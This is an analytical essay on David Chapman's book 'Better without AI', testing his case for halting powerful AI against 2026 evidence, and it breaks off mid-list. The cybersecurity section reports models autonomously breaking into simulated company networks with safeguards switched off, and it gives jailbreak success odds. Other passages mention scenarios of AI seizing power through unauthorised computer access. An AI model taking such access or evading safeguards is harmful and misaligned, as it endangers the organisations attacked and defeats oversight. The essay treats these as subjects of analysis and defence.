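# David Chapman's case against building powerful AI

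## Why Chapman says AI should be shut down

David Chapman, a writer who trained as an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, argues that people should stop building powerful AI. He makes the case in *Better without AI* (2023), which he first published free on the web. Cloud Pattern Press issued the paperback, subtitled *How to avert a moderate apocalypse... and create a future we would like*, on 29 December 2023. The web version had readers by 1 June of that year, when the security technologist Bruce Schneier recommended Chapman as "good on scary AI" in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. The same site has *Gradient Dissent*, a technical companion on the defects of neural networks. Most current AI runs on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour engineers set by using examples to adjust many numbers instead of writing rules by hand.

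In *About my sites*, Chapman says he has a PhD in AI from MIT and a first degree in mathematics, and that he founded, ran and sold a biotech informatics company. He suspects the company is why he is practical and uninterested in philosophical theories that the world is very different from how it looks. He also summarizes his view that AI is harmful and risky, that promises of an AI utopia "lack any specific substance", and that people can probably get the hoped-for benefits some other way.

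Chapman says research on the dangers of AI has split between two fields. AI ethics deals with states and companies that use existing systems to sort people unfairly, often along old lines of discrimination. AI safety deals with hypothetical future systems that could exterminate humanity. He takes both seriously but writes about the "broad middle ground" between them, which covers disasters that are worse than a few million deaths but short of extinction. He calls these medium-sized or moderate apocalypses and puts the top of the range at "our history's worst wars and oppressions". Most of the book's practical part describes seven kinds of action against them.

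Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a later blog post that sorts the ways AI could turn out badly, includes a similar category, a "hot mess" in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single cause.

### No known path to a good outcome

Chapman argues that nobody knows how current AI systems work, what they can do, or what wider effects they will have, yet they are startlingly powerful. He regards that combination as dangerous in itself. Without a technical understanding of these systems, people who worry about AI write scenarios, which are stories about what it might do. By Chapman's count, they have produced a few dozen reasonably detailed and plausible scenarios with bad outcomes, but he sees "zero specific paths to good outcomes". He concludes that humanity should shut AI down unless someone finds a path with a minimal chance of catastrophe,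 and he promises to reverse his view if someone does.

This puts the burden of proof on the builders. A software company can normally sell a product until somebody shows that it does harm. Under Chapman's rule, a critic doesn't have to show that catastrophe is probable, because the builders' failure to describe how things go well is reason enough to stop. Medicines regulators treat drug companies similarly. But a drug company can run a trial on a few hundred volunteers, whereas nobody can test what AI does to a whole society without releasing it into one.

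The wording of Chapman's argument changed between an early excerpt and the later introduction. In the excerpt, he counted good and bad scenarios and had "found zero that lead to good outcomes". He wanted "some specific beneficial path" and "some confidence in taking it" before anyone went ahead. In the introduction, he says he has found no specific paths, and he requires a path to carry only a minimal chance of catastrophe. The early claim was easy to refute because anyone can make up a scenario in which AI turns out well. The later claim is harder to refute, but it sets a much stricter test for builders, since a plan with a four-in-five chance of success might inspire some confidence and still fail the test.

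One reader of the early excerpt denied the claim, arguing that good scenarios do exist. This reader's main hope was the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that very different learning systems will tend to form much the same concepts that people use. If even a weak form of it holds, engineers would find it far easier to give an AI goals that match human ones. The reader added that predicted catastrophes have rarely happened. The objection is fair against the early wording but weaker against the later wording, because a scenario that depends on an unproved conjecture is hardly a route that anyone could take with confidence.

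A better candidate is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how well things could go, by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Yet in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei finds it "deeply unclear" whether society's institutions are mature enough to wield the power that AI is about to give them. One of the best-known descriptions of a good future with AI therefore comes from someone who has open doubts about getting there, which is roughly Chapman's complaint.

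The tally doesn't show how probable the bad outcomes are, because the number of scenarios depends on how finely writers divide them and on what they looked for. Suppose, for illustration, that there are thirty bad scenarios, each with a probability of 0.5%, and that no two can happen together. Their combined probability is 15%. The other 85% could belong to a single outcome in which institutions adjust piecemeal and muddle through, which nobody has written up because it makes a dull story. Every written scenario would then be bad, even though a tolerable outcome was more than five times as likely as a bad one. Each detail added to a story also lowers the chance that exactly that story comes true, so anyone who demands a *specific* good path is asking for something that would look improbable in advance even if things were going to turn out well.

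In the comments on chavenet's *Moderate apocalypses* (2025), a post about the book on the community site MetaFilter, klangklangston complained that Chapman dismisses the work of thinking through how likely his scenarios are, and so oversells some weak ones. The post on Windows on Theory does attempt this. It assumes that advanced AI has turned out badly, then guesses at the likelihood of the different ways this could have happened.

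The tally makes more sense as evidence of ignorance. Chapman is then proposing a rule that people should not proceed with a powerful technology when the possible damage is enormous and nobody can describe how it would go right. Many people would accept such a rule for a new pathogen, but it also assumes that stopping would do little harm. If stopping AI meant forgoing cures for major diseases, people would die as a result, and advocates of stopping would also have to describe a specific path to a good outcome. So the burden of proof falls on the builders only if Chapman is also right that existing AI does little net good and that the future benefits are available without AI.

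### Harm now, and the advice to fear power

Chapman argues that existing and near-future AI systems are net harmful whatever their long-term risks, according to the summary of his chapter in *AI Is Net Harmful, and, A Negative Public Image For AI* (2024), an episode of the audiobook edition. He wants people to shut these systems down and not "pussyfoot around" in the hope of making them safe. If he is right, finding a safe path for future AI would not justify keeping current systems in use.

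It is hard to show that AI does "net" harm, because that means weighing its harms against its benefits, and no one has an agreed method for comparing a misdiagnosis avoided with a newspaper ruined. Listing the harms is easy, and people who favour the technology do it too. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) lists deadlier warfare, the exploitation of data labellers in poor countries, the unpaid use of creators' work, heavy energy demand and a growing concentration of control in large technology companies, but it also urges scientists not to accept harm from AI as inevitable.

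Chapman's case also depends heavily on what counts as AI. He includes recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or advertisements each person sees, and he calls the large advertising-funded companies that run them Mooglebook. Another MetaFilter commenter, Anonymous Function, objected that he files corporate behaviour, web advertising and assorted social ills under "AI". The objection has some merit, because the case for net harm is much weaker without recommenders. Even if they count as AI, halting work on systems such as ChatGPT would leave in place some of the harms that trouble him most.

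Recommenders also drive his most distinctive disaster scenario. Companies tune them to hold attention, and without anyone intending it, they produce new viral belief systems, which Chapman calls artificial ideologies. These provoke people into political conflict that can end in world war. Governments take drastic actions that their own leaders cannot make sense of, university curricula turn bizarre, and once-respected information sources publish persuasive nonsense. People sink into helplessness, or revolt against the machines and wreck systems they need to survive. None of this requires a machine to have desires. According to the chapter, as Matt Arnold reads it with Chapman's permission on the podcast *Fluidity*, the decay of critical institutions to the point of collapse seems "not just likely, but well under way".

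Klangklangston thought this took an "overly-online view of human behavior" and badly underrated how well people adapt. The two sides disagree about why many institutions have lost public trust. Wars, recessions and the institutions' own failures could have caused the loss, with recommenders only speeding it up. Chapman's scenario depends on recommenders being a main cause, and a long list of bizarre public events cannot show whether they are.

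Chapman's preference for mechanisms over monsters also leads him to advise fearing power rather than intelligence. Most stories of AI catastrophe feature what he calls Scary AI, a future kind of system that nobody can define clearly. People who tell these stories assume that an AI far cleverer than people would gain superpowers. They often argue that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, so something cleverer than humans would dominate humans. Chapman replies that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. The technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the leap in power since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from a rise in innate intelligence. He would rather people identify specific, plausible powers and guard against the harm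 each could do.

His history shows that intelligence alone is not enough for power. Intelligence still matters, though, since chimpanzees have had just as long as humans and have not built steam engines. Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal*, also locates the danger in raw power and in lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, but he expects artificial superintelligence to confer that power. Recent models give some support to Nielsen's version, because a specific, dangerous power arrived in the same system as broader ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's general-purpose model achieved record results on mathematics and science tests. The same model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Chapman's advice remains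 a sensible guide to what needs defending, but someone who watches only for powers may be late to see where they come from.

### Faster science by other means

The strongest motive for building powerful AI is altruistic. Its supporters expect it to speed up science, especially medicine. Chapman suggests that AI may be unnecessary for this, "or even irrelevant". He says people already know how to make science much faster, which Arnold's account of the chapter describes as "by getting out of the way". Chapman would remove the obstacles that institutions create for scientists, find out what exceptional scientists do differently, and try to train mediocre ones to do it. He also wants more of the uncommon social groupings that tend to produce breakthroughs, which he calls "scenius". He thinks proposals to speed up progress by having AI automate experiments are mistaken.

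Chapman makes one exception for narrow AI, which is built for a single technical task. He thinks it is probably feasible, useful and safe, and he favours building it.

Other writers have reached similar positions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes how better methods lead to useful applications and then to wide adoption, with limits on how fast each stage can happen. If most of the delay comes after the discovery, using smarter AI to make discoveries saves less time than enthusiasts expect. *Keep The Future Human* argues that "Tool AI", which is smaller and more specialised than the largest models, could provide almost everything people want without general AI. Its proposal would limit computing power but still allow a very large AI industry. Chapman sees a smaller role for AI, because he expects most of the gain to come from better-run science.

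Results from 2026 support his exception. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were 12% less common, though that difference was not statistically significant. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) described a Google DeepMind model whose three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which gives people on the coast an extra day to evacuate.

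Each system does one task with an expert still in charge, and neither required building a general AI. But both use neural networks, which is awkward for Chapman because he holds that machine learning is unfixably unreliable. To welcome them, he has to accept that careful testing can make an unreliable technique good enough for one well-defined job.

### What general-purpose models achieved in 2026

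General-purpose models are harder for him to accommodate, and they have advanced furthest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is so hard that experts expect no fast way to do it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

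In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network. The method uses no randomness, and its running time is proportional to the network's size. Finding such a method had also been an open problem for decades. Aaronson (November 2026) recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that also writes emails and computer code.

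The change came quickly. In *AI in mathematics 2026 from assistant to top researcher*, kubuondr (2026) recalls mathematicians saying only seven weeks earlier that AI could carry out work but not decide its direction. kubuondr is a working mathematician who volunteers for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and has no obvious reason to flatter the industry.

The evidence from biology is more mixed. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a model trained specially on proteins, which fits Chapman's exception well enough. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) then showed the company's general models designing new proteins through reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. *OpenAI says 11%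 of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026) puts the share of designs that bound at about 11%. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and pick candidates, so the work used both general and narrow AI.

Chapman can no longer call powerful AI irrelevant to progress, at least in mathematics. Calling it "unnecessary" is a weaker claim and harder to refute, since better-run universities might eventually have produced the same theorems. But institutional obstacles are a poor explanation for slow progress in mathematics, where problems stayed open for decades even though mathematicians need no laboratory or ethics board.

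His diagnosis holds up better in medicine. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), which covered an early case of a general model contributing to bench science, noted that AI's gains had come more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on real-world experiments. Even if a model proposes a drug in an afternoon, researchers still have to wait for the trial.

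Mathematicians have supplied a reply that Chapman could use. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a statement against AI companies' race to solve famous problems. Terence Tao and colleagues (September 2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accept that AI can now solve major problems, but write that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, had already named the expansion of human understanding as the discipline's primary goal. Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that Tao called on the field to examine its goals and values at the July congress of mathematicians. If these mathematicians are right, the number of solved problems overstates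 what AI has contributed to mathematics.

The reply holds up to a point in pure mathematics, but people can still come to understand an AI proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, Aaronson (November 2026) wrote that human experts had gone through and understood the proof of another AI result, on the limits of quantum computers. The reply does little for Chapman outside mathematics. The altruistic case for AI is mostly about medicine, and a patient whose tumour shrinks benefits whether or not anybody understands the drug. If general-purpose models come to find treatments as they have found proofs, stopping them would lead to deaths that those treatments could have prevented, and Chapman would have to show that the risk from AI justifies that loss.

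## Measures against surveillance, insecure computers and unreliable AI

Chapman recommends seven near-term measures that could reduce the damage even if nobody shuts AI down. He wants people to end digital surveillance, develop and mandate intrinsic cybersecurity, mistrust machine learning, use science and engineering to understand AI's risks and make it safer, reject artificial ideology, recognise that AI is probably net harmful, and give it a negative public image. According to Fluidity's audiobook episode *Practical Actions You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance* (2023), he has suggestions for the general public, computer professionals, AI ethics and safety organisations, funders and governments. He considers the measures complementary and does not guarantee that any will work.

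### Ending digital surveillance

Companies record what people read, buy and search for online, and often where they carry their phones. Chapman considers the resulting databases a main resource for harmful AI, and he expects that eliminating them would ease several major risks. The clearest case is recommender systems, which use records of what has held someone's attention to pick something similar. Without those records, they would have to fall back on whatever is popular with everyone.

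*How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) describes how the data can also be used to screen people. A bank that claims to predict what people will do with a loan can use the prediction to decide who gets one, and a college can screen applicants the same way. Once someone uses AI to "know" something about a person, someone else will sell that knowledge on.

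Chapman thinks both technical and political approaches can work. For individuals, the notes to the audiobook episode link to privacy guides and to an FBI notice that recommends installing an ad blocker. For people who want to change the law, they link to the campaign pages of two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and European Digital Rights. They also link to a 2022 lawsuit in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company Kochava of selling data that tracked people at reproductive health clinics and places of worship.

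A blocker protects only the person who installs it, so most of the effect would have to come from law. American law has a poor record on privacy, and Ozer (2025) traces the problem to the 1970s. Californians added a right to privacy to their state constitution in November 1972, and a federal committee was then considering how to protect people in the computer age, but the decade ended without a comprehensive federal privacy law. Instead, the country developed a tradition of weak procedural safeguards that left room for both business profit and government surveillance. AFT's *People Power and Advancing Rights, Justice, and Democracy in the AI Age* describes technology companies and government as often acting together as a well-funded surveillance lobby. The government also buys personal data, which gives it a reason not to ban the trade. Schneier (2025), in *Entries Tagged "data collection"*,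 highlighted news that airlines had secretly sold it passenger records.

Even complete success would do little to hold back text generators. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) lists the model's training data as public information from the internet, information from partner companies, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI also says it filters the data to reduce personal information. The list doesn't include advertising databases, so destroying them would probably not have delayed GPT-5.

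However, chatbots also collect personal information. Schneier quoted a user who was startled by how much ChatGPT had recorded about him, including a tally of his good and bad interactions, even though he used a competing product more. Schneier expects such systems to "open a whole new world of intimate surveillance". A law against web tracking alone would not cover these profiles, because users supply the information themselves when they ask for help. Chapman's measure would therefore weaken recommenders and predictive scoring most, and it would need to cover chatbot histories to remain useful as people move to chatbots.

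### Making computers harder to break into

In many AI disaster scenarios, a system gains power by getting unauthorised access to computers. Chapman says this is easy now because companies have little incentive to take security seriously, which leaves nearly all systems "radically insecure". He wants computer professionals to develop better security and governments to require it. He calls this security "intrinsic", which suggests that engineers would design it into a system from the start. It would help against criminals using AI tools and against an AI acting alone, and nobody would have to settle how intelligent the attacker was.

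British officials give much the same diagnosis. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. The agency's head, Richard Horne, says the danger comes from vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find and exploit on a vast scale, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

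The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, has measured how quickly the threat is growing. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at an attack that the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The institute then built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that both models broke into the hardest of these in every completed run, without human help. That network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it.

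The institute put GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But the lack of defenders matters less for a business that has no security team. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and install fixes slowly. Some of them may have reasonably assumed that attackers would not bother with a firm that offered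 so little reward, but if an attack costs $168, even a dental practice may be worth attacking.

Reports from outside the laboratory have begun to point the same way. In September, the NCSC had not seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. By 24 November, it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were using cheap open models or buying illegal access to commercial ones, so a company's safeguards on its own product would have stopped only some of them. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and better-maintained systems would have resisted many of the attacks, which supports Chapman's emphasis on basic security.

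AI also helps defenders. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, which matters because defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it.

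Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, argues that finding flaws helps defenders even more than attackers, because a defender can repair a flaw permanently. Developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a single month this autumn. Yet a repair protects only the organisations that install it, and those that lag behind in technology are slow to do so. Schneier also warns that AI-written programs are generally full of new vulnerabilities, partly because the people who order them don't understand the code.

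Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, says that Chismon began his argument with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offence is a technical problem and defence a political one. An attacker can run an AI agent and accept some breakage, but a hospital can't let one rewrite its systems overnight. If Chismon is right, better tools will not be enough, and the mandate is the important part of Chapman's measure, because somebody has to make organisations pay for repairs they have put off for years.

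Project Glasswing complicates Chapman's wider case, because it relies on the kind of powerful model he wants people to stop building. He could answer that a halt would also stop attackers' tools from improving while slow organisations caught up. That answer is reasonable, though it assumes those organisations would use the time.

### Mistrusting machine learning

Chapman says that the technologies underlying current AI are "inherently, unfixably unreliable", and that people should deprecate, avoid, regulate and replace them. He is concerned about the harm caused when an organisation misplaces its trust in a system and lets it make decisions that it will sometimes get badly wrong. Regulation is a job for governments, but any manager can decide not to install a system, and any programmer can argue for a different technique.

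Medicine is a hard test of this advice. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. In these cases, a patient who avoided the system because it was unreliable would have been much less likely to get a correct diagnosis from a physician.

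Inzlicht argues in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)* that predictive algorithms should be compared with the fallible people who would otherwise decide. Algorithms that use structured data predict job performance better than managers who rely on intuition in unstructured interviews. They can also reduce parole boards' errors, so that fewer low-risk people stay in prison and fewer high-risk people are released.

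That comparison is decisive only if average accuracy is what counts. A diagnostic system that is wrong in 17% of hard cases could be useful if a doctor can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong, or if a later test exposes the mistake. It is more dangerous if its errors look as convincing as its correct answers. A flaw in a widely used model can also produce the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas human errors vary from one doctor to the next. The Microsoft study used simulated cases, and in practice a generalist would usually consult a specialist about a case that hard.

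Arnold's notes to Chapman's chapter on artificial neurons link to Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, which describes a predictive tool Toronto used to decide whether its beaches were safe for swimming. The tool's developer claimed more than 90% accuracy, but the beaches stayed open on most of the days when the water was unsafe. Safe days were common enough to keep the average high even though the tool usually failed at its most important task, detecting unsafe water.

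Averages are even less informative when someone is looking for the failures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help in tests worded to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can still have a good chance of succeeding by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers high-risk, so the attacker's true odds could be better or worse.

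The improvement from 59% to 91.5% counts against "unfixably", at least if a fix means making failures rarer. If it means guaranteeing that they won't happen, Chapman's claim is more plausible. The internet security engineer Eric Rescorla, writing as ekr (2026), says that AI models can misbehave and do serious damage even when nobody is attacking them, and that nobody presently knows how to eliminate the risk. This is a weaker claim than "unfixably", because it leaves open whether someone will find out how.

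This supports a narrower rule than Chapman's. An organisation has good reason to use an unreliable model where somebody can check its answers and a mistake is survivable, and good reason to refuse where an attacker can choose the input or a single failure would be disastrous. Many organisations don't make this distinction. rysiek (2026), in *AI will compromise your cybersecurity posture*, argues that the mundane danger is that companies hurriedly connect complex, poorly understood systems to their other software, which leads to leaks and break-ins. If so, mistrust of machine learning would also serve Chapman's cybersecurity measure, because a company that declines to install a chatbot has one fewer entry point to defend.

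### Resisting artificial ideology

Of Chapman's measures, the one against artificial ideology requires the most from individuals. He warns that the viral belief systems that recommenders create may cause social collapse unless people confront them directly, and he tells readers that they can resist. If enough people stopped responding to such material, recommenders would show it less often. But one person's refusal makes almost no difference, and people who already hold an ideology rarely think that a machine gave it to them.

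An audiobook episode on Chapman's disaster scenario mentions Scott Alexander's short story *Sort By Controversial*, in which programmers accidentally create software that writes statements perfectly suited to turning people against each other. The story illustrates the worry but is fiction, and sceptics doubt that anything similar could happen on the scale Chapman fears. In a comment on chavenet's post, klangklangston complained about an overly online view of people, rejected Chapman's account of political institutions as resting on a deterministic view of human behaviour that history doesn't support, and mocked the idea that artificial ideologies have made capitalism irrelevant.

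Experimental evidence partly supports each side. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in polarisation. The chronological feeds also contained more political and untrustworthy material, which may have offset some of the benefit.

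Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed the content of feeds more precisely. During the 2024 US election campaign, they used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. For ten days they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. People who saw fewer of these posts felt roughly two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt roughly two points colder.

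So ranking can change political feeling, and klangklangston's objection is too strong if it means that feeds have no real effect. But a change of two points is much less than a collapse of institutions. Neither experiment can rule out Chapman's scenario, because each changed the feeds of some individuals for weeks or months while the society around them stayed the same. Effects could build up over years as politicians and journalists adjust to what spreads, or people could grow used to provocation and learn to ignore it, and nobody has run an experiment long or large enough to test these possibilities.

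The later experiment suggests a better remedy than personal resistance. Moving hostile posts down the feed helped people without any effort on their part, and it didn't significantly change how often they liked or reposted. A regulator could ask companies to do the same, although it would have to decide which political posts count as hostile.

### Consumer protection

One early reviewer of the book reads much of this programme as consumer protection. On this reading, Chapman wants stricter rules on data collection, and he wants people to treat AI-generated content as a hazard that deserves legal and social penalties, like carcinogens in products or goods made with slave labour. The reviewer thinks Chapman dismisses theoretical work on AI safety too quickly, but likes the approach because consumer protection has won real victories and needs different skills from theoretical work. A parent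 or local councillor, for example, can campaign against a product without understanding how a neural network learns.

Others have begun similar work. Dash (2026) suggests personal actions against the threats that large AI companies pose to children, such as persuading an employer to leave the social network X, but insists that only systemic change can stop many of the harms. State officials have more power. Usable Buildings notes that in late 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General warned Google, Apple, Meta and OpenAI that they "may be held accountable" for what their generative AI produces. At about the same time, President Trump issued an executive order challenging state regulation of AI, so the officials most willing to act may lose some of their power.

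Consumer protection works best when an identifiable product injures the person who uses it, as when a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice or an app sells its users' locations. It is less suited to cases where an intruder uses somebody else's AI model to break into a hospital's network, since the hospital never bought the model and may not find out which one it was. It is even less suited to artificial ideology, where a lawyer would have to show a court that a particular feed had damaged a whole society in small steps.

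## Reducing the money and prestige of AI research

Chapman also wants to weaken the research that produces these systems. He thinks it gets more money and respect than it deserves, and he proposes to reduce both by giving AI a bad public image. His proposal is based on his low opinion of AI research as science and engineering, and on his theory about why companies pay for it.

### Neither science nor engineering

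In his 2018 essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, Chapman argues that AI researchers often publish work that looks like an experiment but tests no hypothesis. Typically, they apply one kind of program to one kind of task and report the percentage of answers it got right. To learn more than how well that program did, they would have to vary the program and the task systematically until they knew what caused the success, and then try rival programs too. Chapman says that many researchers do some of this, but few have a reason to do the rest because the field's culture is to compete for the best score on shared tests.

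Chapman has seen other researchers make the same mistake before, and he made it himself. Early AI researchers wrote programs that built labelled graphs, called the graphs "knowledge", and concluded that they had explained something about the mind. For decades they didn't test these theories rigorously. When they did, they found that nearly all of them were false, and the research programme collapsed around 1990. Chapman compares AI with social psychology before its replication crisis, when researchers rarely reported failures or repeated each other's work.

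Chapman also thinks AI demonstrations mislead people, including the researchers who give them, about what else the systems can do. In the same way, a viewer of a 1950s advertisement for an automatic dishwasher might have imagined a robot standing at the sink and reasonably expected it to make the beds as well.

Chapman doubts that even good AI research answers the right questions. *Do AI As Science Instead* (Arnold, 2024) summarises Chapman's view that the best of it is "scientifically excellent" but mostly treats the model as a black box and studies what happens during training. Such research might show how quickly errors fall as engineers add data, but not why a finished model recommends the wrong dose to a patient.

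Chapman also disputes that most AI work is engineering. Engineers apply well-understood methods to well-defined problems and know how far they can rely on the result. He says AI researchers understand few of their methods well and often work on toy problems. A company may raise the click rate on its advertisements by 0.73%, but if nobody knows why, the gain "might reverse tomorrow". He argues that enforcing engineering norms could make AI considerably safer.

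Other researchers share part of this criticism. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues that most AI benchmarks predict real-world performance poorly, and that exams written for people, such as medical licensing tests, rest on assumptions that don't hold for machines. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an August article in *Science* that calls for a fundamental rethink of how people evaluate AI progress.

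Chapman's forecast has held up less well than his criticism. In the 2018 essay, he said he didn't think machine learning research was on the path to general-purpose machines, any more than dishwashers had been on the path to household robots. General-purpose models have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Such proofs are much harder to dismiss than demonstrations because mathematicians can check every step. Researchers built these models with much of the unguided tinkering he deplores. Poor science evidently hasn't prevented powerful systems, so his criticism now applies mainly to safety.

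### Backpropaganda

Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each number in the network contributed to an error so that software can adjust the numbers to reduce the error. Chapman uses the pun "backpropaganda" for a collection of misleading ways of talking about these networks. The most important is the suggestion that they work like brains.

The comparison between artificial neural networks and brains dates to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that each brain cell could be thought of as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, 2025). Chapman considers this a reasonable model for its time. Since then, AI researchers have changed the model to make it compute better, while neuroscientists have found that real neurons are far more complex. Chapman says that, as far as anyone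 knows, artificial and biological networks work entirely differently, although people understand brains too poorly to rule out backpropagation in them.

Chapman says that everyone in the field knows neural networks do not work like human brains, but that senior researchers still often talk as if they did because the comparison is a useful excuse. He invents a conversation in which a researcher says neural networks are promising because they work like human brains. When asked whether it is a problem that nobody can explain the networks, the researcher replies that nobody can explain brains either, and brains work. When asked whether someone should try harder to find out, the researcher says this is probably impossible because brains are holistic. Chapman concedes that the conversation may be a comic exaggeration.

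Backpropaganda probably does less to sustain AI now than it did in 2018, because customers can try a model and lenders can look at a company's sales without having any opinion about neurons. Backpropaganda could still do harm inside the field if it persuades researchers that looking for an explanation is pointless.

### The research he favours

Chapman wants more research into what algorithm a finished system follows when it does a task that people care about. According to Arnold's summaries of *Gradient Dissent*, research on image classifiers shows that such algorithms can be found. Those programs are powerful because they check for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns at once. An engineer who knows this can predict some of their failures. For example, a program that relies on spots may mistake a leopard-print sofa for a leopard.

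He also wants researchers to look for replacements for neural networks. He thinks the defects of text generators, including their unreliability and cost, are inherent in the technology, and that "quite different methods" could plausibly remedy them. The notes to that chapter link to several papers on language models that retrieve text from a large database. Chapman asks whether better text generators would be good or bad. The question is relevant to his case because a cheaper and more reliable text generator would also be more powerful.

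This research is less neglected than when he wrote. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas internally before it answered Austin. When they replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. This is close to what Chapman asked for, because it explains how a finished text generator does a specific task. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and tracing one answer falls far short of predicting when a model will fail.

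The researchers worked at Anthropic, on Anthropic's model. This is a problem for anyone who wants to cut AI funding in general, because a company that loses money may cut its safety research before it cuts its products. Chapman's own essay also says that, economically, AI research "has been well worth the money spent on it", because it had produced many of the most important advances in software. He could reply that those benefits came from methods that engineers eventually understood, and that the dangers have grown since 2018, but his case for cutting the money would then rest on danger rather than waste.

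### Who pays for AI, and why

The funding argument, which *AI Is Net Harmful, and, A Negative Public Image For AI* summarises, has four links:

1. Most funding for AI research comes from the advertising industry.
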